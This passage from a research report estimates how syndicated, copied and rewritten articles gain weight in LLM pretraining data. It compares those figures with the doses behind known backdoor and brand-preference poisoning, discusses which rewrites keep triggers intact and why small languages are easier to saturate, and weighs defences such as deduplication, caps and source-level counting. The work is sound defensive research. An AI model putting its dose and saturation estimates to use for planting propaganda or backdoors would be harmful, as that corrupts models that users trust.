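| 45% or 8.3% of pages reach the corpus, instead of 20% | 4.7 or 15 | 14 or 74 | 68 or 79 |
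| No site text, or 150 words | 5 or 29 | 26 or 63 | 70 or 79 |
| 10 or 40 snapshots | No change | 16 or 61 | No change |
| A rewrite is worth 0.2 or 1 | – | – | 41 or 121 |
| No translations, or all translation inputs at their high values | – | – | 56 or 126 |
| The original is certain to reach the corpus | 1.5 | 5.9 | 14 |
| Matches must also have a similarity of at least 0.8 | 300 | 300 | 165 |

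The matching rule has the largest effect on verbatim copies. Two pages that carry the same article, each with 100 words of its own site text, have a similarity of about 0.75, so a developer who requires 0.8 to remove a duplicate keeps both. The multiplier then equals the number of pages, regardless of what share of them reaches the corpus.

In case (c), the original's own chance of reaching the corpus matters most, followed by the value of a rewrite. Measuring that value more accurately would improve the estimate more than measuring crawling more accurately, because the crawl rate largely cancels out for copies that deduplication can't match.

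### Compared with the dose for a backdoor

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents, each with different text. By that standard, cases (a) and (b) each supply one distinct document, however often the model sees it. If repeated exposures count as much as new documents, reaching 250 would take about 170 such articles in case (a) and 11 in case (b), compared with 1,250 and 330 without copies.

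Rewriting removes most triggers, so most of the 31 exposures in case (c) would not help plant a backdoor. If 6.7% of rewrites keep the trigger, the highest rate Graf and colleagues found for a trigger-based attack, the English copies supply about 2.5 exposures with the trigger intact. Translations might add a few more if the translation software leaves the trigger unchanged. Rewriting therefore gives a backdoor little more exposure than verbatim copying does in case (a).

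The exposures are also smaller than those that have shifted brand preferences. At about 930 tokens per page, case (b) supplies 21,000 tokens and case (c) supplies 29,000, which is 4–6% of the half-million tokens in the lowest effective dose.

They may still be enough for a model to memorise some wording. In the *Hubble* model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages showed clear signs of memorisation after four copies, and verbatim reproduction began to increase at 16. Case (a) is below both numbers and case (b) is above both. A commercial corpus is more than a hundred times larger, which would probably weaken the effect.

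### Share of the corpus and share of a topic

In a corpus of 10 billion documents, none of the three cases supplies more than about four documents in a billion. For a contested claim, it is more useful to compare the article with other text on the same topic. The table shows the article's share of the English documents on a topic, depending on how many other pages about that topic have reached the corpus. In case (b), those pages also appear 3.8 times each.

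| Other pages on the topic | Original alone | Case (a) | Case (b) | Case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 11% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.42% |

In case (c), if the other 50 pages all contradict the claim and every document counts equally, a model that reproduces the mix of answers in its training data would give the false answer 30% of the time. Counting each rewrite as half a document lowers this to 18%. With 5,000 contradicting pages, the same 300 copies have almost no effect.

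Chinese state-coordinated news shows a similar difference in a real corpus. *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*, by yaqil, reports that such news makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but 8–24% of those about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party's central institutions.

The size of the language matters too. Li, Haider and colleagues counted 699 million Russian pages in FineWeb2 but only 166,000 Uyghur ones. State media supplied about 7 million of the Russian pages (1.0%) and about 30,000 of the Uyghur ones (17.8%). It therefore had more than 200 times as many pages in Russian as in Uyghur, but its share of the Uyghur pages was about 18 times as large.

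A rare topic in a small language combines the two effects. Suppose one page in 10,000 is about a certain dispute, and 20 rewritten versions of an article about it reach the corpus. In Russian, they would join about 70,000 other pages and make up 0.03% of the text on the dispute. In Uyghur, they would join about 17 pages and make up more than half.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that each page reaches the corpus independently of the others. But pages in one network often share a template and an owner, so a blocklist or filter may accept or reject them all together. If all 300 pages together had a single 20% chance of reaching the corpus, the multiplier would fall from 7.5 to 3.5 in case (a) and from 30 to about 8 in case (b). The average for rewrites would stay the same, but the outcome would be either about 100 exposures or none.

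Adding up exposures also ignores how much information the copies share. Under the formula from Kazdan and colleagues, if versions of a text have a gradient similarity of 0.3, the 41 documents in case (c) contain only as much independent information as about three unrelated ones. All 41 may still reinforce the claim, but later ones could add less. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure raised the probability the model assigned to a fact, but that the gain faded as training continued, so one or two exposures in a run of trillions of tokens may have little lasting effect.

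Developers of closed models may use very different pipelines. If the developer in case (a) weighted documents by their number of duplicates, as in TxT360, the multiplier would rise from 7.5 to about 16. If the developer instead added five machine rewrites of every document, and 65% of the rewrites kept the claim, exposures to the article's claim would rise from 1.5 to about 6.4. The multiplier would not change, because exposures from the original alone would grow by the same factor.

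The estimate covers only pretraining. Instruction tuning removed most of the brand preference in the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic later training. A multiplier of 71 might therefore not visibly change the finished chatbot.

The multipliers also don't account for text that contradicts the claim. The topic shares include such text, but they assume that nobody copies the 50 or 5,000 other pages. If ten outlets each published their own correction and 20% of those corrections reached the corpus, they would add two documents, slightly more than the 1.5 that remain from 300 verbatim copies in case (a).

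## Ways to limit the weight of copied text

Developers can keep copies out of the corpus, remove those that get in, train less often on those that remain, or treat sites that publish the same material as one source. Most of these methods exist to save computing power or raise benchmark scores, and few researchers have tested them against poisoned text.

### Audits and blocklists

Anyone can search Common Crawl's index by web address, so checking it for a known propaganda site takes little computation. DFRLab, which counted the Pravda network's pages this way, recommends that developers run such audits and remove what they find before training. It thinks smaller companies and developers of open-weight models need these audits most, because they rely more on public crawls and tend to filter them less rigorously.

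An audit by address can only find text from the domains on its list. heise online's *Poisoning training data* puts the Pravda network at 150 sites, while Brandizzi lists 306 domains. A developer can't block a new domain until someone has found it and linked it to the network, and it can publish in the meantime. Lists can also miss old domains. Li, Haider and colleagues looked up the current addresses of state media outlets, and warn that outlets that have moved may be under-represented in earlier crawls.

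A blocklist misses copies on unrelated sites. Blocking every known government and news domain would have left almost 88% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated news. Searching for the text itself finds more copies, but it requires more computation and a collection of known articles, and it misses thorough rewrites.

The Latvian company Tilde blocked listed domains but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian data for its multilingual model (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and removed topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This cut about 5% of the Russian documents. The method works without knowing who published a text, but it also removes accurate reporting on the same subjects, including reports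 that contradict the propaganda.

Filters that look for unusual examples seem unlikely to do better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary ones, and a well-written propaganda article similarly resembles ordinary news.

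### Comments and changes between snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose several defences against text that outsiders add to other people's pages, but have not tested them:

- Text extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. This would cost little text, since only 3.4% of pages had detectable comments, but some of those comments contain useful advice.
- Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By the team's figures, these are about 0.8% of all pages. The penalty would also fall on accurate articles that happen to have an open comment section.
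- Developers could compare captures of the same page and flag those with new user-submitted text. This could catch comments added long after publication, but would also flag ordinary discussions. About 31% of the pages in the May 2026 snapshot had no earlier capture to compare.

Site owners can also require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate what they write. WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there could protect a large part of the web. But these measures would do little against a syndicated article, which is the main text of its page and may be false from the day it appears.

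### Removing more of the copies

Deduplicating across snapshots helps most clearly with verbatim copies. In the central estimate for 300 identical articles, it leaves 1.5 exposures instead of 22.5.

Deduplication need not reduce model quality much. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used MinHash to deduplicate all of FineWeb-Edu, reducing it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on deduplicated text averaged 51.51 on eight benchmarks, compared with 51.89 for the other. However, that run used less than a third of the deduplicated text. A developer training on more than 1.01 trillion tokens would have to repeat documents or find more text.

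Computing power also limits deduplication. The Tilde team searched most languages in full for duplicates, but searched French and German only within each source and found English too large for its tool. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers saved computation by sometimes removing documents from highly repetitive groups without the full edit-distance check. This should help against heavily copied articles, but it may also remove distinct documents in the same groups.

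Finding rewritten copies requires comparing the meaning of documents. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues compared embeddings after running MinHash and removed another 19.4% of the documents. Leaving out this step lowered benchmark scores. The duplicates they found were mainly template pages and repeat captures, so the figure is weak evidence about rewritten news.

Many matches were not true duplicates, including 37.5% of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and 85% of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. The team therefore gave each match 2 to 8 points, depending on its similarity, and removed a document only if its matches totaled at least 10 points. This lowered the two error rates to 28% and 44%. Since one match is worth at most 8 points, an article and a single rewrite of it would both stay. A large group of rewrites is more likely to reach the threshold.

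Comparing shorter passages might catch a claim pasted into an otherwise unrelated page. *ManufactuBERT* compared 512-token chunks instead of whole documents, but this took more computation and did not improve the model's score on the one benchmark checked. Developers who judge deduplication by benchmarks have little reason to compare chunks.

Embeddings can also match translations, as *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) notes. Kazdan and colleagues found that translations act more like exact duplicates in more capable models, so there is more reason to match them as models improve. But a multilingual model needs text in every language, so keeping the translations and limiting their combined weight would do less damage than deleting all versions except one.

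### Limiting weight without deleting everything

In many pipelines, the weight of copied text already grows more slowly than the number of copies. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) observes that it often grows roughly with the logarithm of that number. The xGen-small developers record how often a document occurs and use the count as one of many signs of quality.

Wang and colleagues set a limit for each repeated passage, usually a line or a few sentences. For a passage of L characters that occurs C times, their program keeps this many copies, rounded up:

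T = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512)

One rule keeps a single copy of each repeated passage of 512 characters or more. The table shows how many times a text counts in training under this rule and others, including a simple logarithm and the weights used for TxT360.

| Rule | 1 copy | 10 copies | 30 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep at most three | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
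| Logarithmic, 1 + log₂ C | 1 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| TxT360 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues, 250-character passage | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues chose this shape because the most repeated passages were mostly menus, licences and advertisements, while those with few copies included quotations and reposted articles. After MinHash, their rule gave an average benchmark score of 52.90, compared with 52.14 for keeping one copy of each passage. The rule defends well against text copied hundreds of times, but poorly against short passages with a few dozen copies, a range that includes many syndicated stories.

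*SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every document but samples those with common wording less often. It uses a simple model of four-token sequences to estimate how common each document's wording is. In tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, this raised average accuracy by 1.77 points, compared with 0.6 for MinHash. It also matched the performance of ordinary training in at least 26% fewer steps.

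The method's range of weights limits its value as a defence. The most common documents had about a tenth of the weight of the least common, so 300 copies of an article would still count at least 30 times as much as one article with unusual wording. The method also reduces the weight of text that merely sounds familiar, such as standard legal language.

### What a cap does to accurate text

Wire reports, laws and public health advice appear on many sites because people find them useful. A cap on copies leaves the model at least one to learn from, but removes the extra weight the text gained from being copied.

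Suppose that a false report and an accurate one about the same event both reach the corpus, one with 300 copies and the other with 3. The false report's share of the text about the event depends on the rule:

| Copies before the cap | No cap | Logarithmic weights | One copy each |
|---|---|---|---|
| False 300, accurate 3 | 99% | 78% | 50% |
| False 3, accurate 300 | 1% | 22% | 50% |

A cap on copies reduces the weight of whichever report has spread further, so it helps when that report is false and does harm when it is accurate. Softer weights reduce both the benefit and the harm. Moderately duplicated documents tend to be of better quality than average, so a strict cap on everything would probably remove useful emphasis more often than it stopped a poisoning campaign. A better rule would be strict only when the copies come from few independent publishers.

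### Counting coordinated sites as one source

Deduplication already produces much of the information needed to find publishers that share articles. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* reads the dataset labels inside each group of duplicates without extra computation. A developer could read the website names the same way and count how often each pair of sites appears in the same group. If two sites share most of their articles, and especially if they publish them within minutes of each other, the developer can treat them as one source.

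In the example above, suppose the 300 false copies come from one network and the 3 accurate copies from three unrelated newspapers. Counting sources instead of pages would cut the false report's share from 99% to 25%. An accurate report with 300 copies from 60 separate publishers would keep a weight of 60.

The main risk is penalising ordinary syndication. Newspapers with the same owner share many articles, and so do subscribers to the same agency. Counting a newspaper chain as one source is reasonable, because its reprints add no independent evidence. Agency subscribers should usually count as separate sources, since they also publish their own reporting. The share of articles that newspapers have in common can help to distinguish chains from agency subscribers.

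The method finds only copies that deduplication can match, so detecting a network that rewrites or translates its articles would require embeddings. Crawl dates are a poor substitute for publication times. A group with 1,000 sites contains about 500,000 pairs of sites, so the program would have to skip boilerplate such as cookie notices.

No developer discussed here has reported using this method on a pretraining corpus. Outside researchers could try it on *Fine PT-PT Web*, whose software can keep every duplicate and label which group it belongs to.

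### Why small languages are hardest to protect

Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can more easily saturate the web in a language with little text. Removing copies may not help much. State media still made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 after deduplication across all snapshots. Most of these state media pages were different articles, so a cap on copies would not affect them.

Blocking the publishers would remove a substantial share of the text in some languages. Government-controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, so removing those pages would cut the Uyghur text by about a tenth. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state outlets supplied 6.8% and 6.4% of pages, all from editorially independent broadcasters, so a ban on state media would remove professionally edited text that would be hard to replace.

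Developers also repeat text in small languages because it is scarce, which repeats any poison left in it. Tilde turned 9.8 billion unique tokens of Latvian into 22.9 billion this way. It also gave languages equal shares of the last quarter of training. The *Hubble* experiments suggest that a model retains text best from that period.

### What developers have disclosed

Leading companies say little about defences in pretraining. In its October 2026 model summaries for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) named only "deduplication and classification" as examples of cleaning methods. It did not say what the classifiers detect or whether deduplication covers all snapshots. The Beam report describes deduplication as general data cleaning, not as a defence. Tilde's propaganda filter is the most specific defence that any of these developers has disclosed.

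Companies may have defences they keep private. Graf and colleagues point out that open pipelines let attackers study the filters, but also let researchers find the filters' weaknesses. In *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that the EU official Chiara Zannini had called on companies to work together on detection. Companies could share lists of coordinated sites without revealing the rest of their pipelines.

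### What cleaning after training can undo

Later training almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. It also weakened the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues taught. DFRLab's claim that the only fix for a poisoned model is to retrain it in full is therefore too strong.

A backdoor that the developer doesn't know about is harder to remove. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes repair methods that require a small set of clean data and access to the model's internals. *BhashaGuard* (2026) adds that the clean data must be representative, which is another difficulty for small languages. Filtering suspicious words out of prompts takes fewer resources but leaves the backdoor in the model's parameters.

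Retraining works only if the developer first finds the poisoned text and its copies. If they remove the original article but miss the rewrites, the new model can learn the same claim again.
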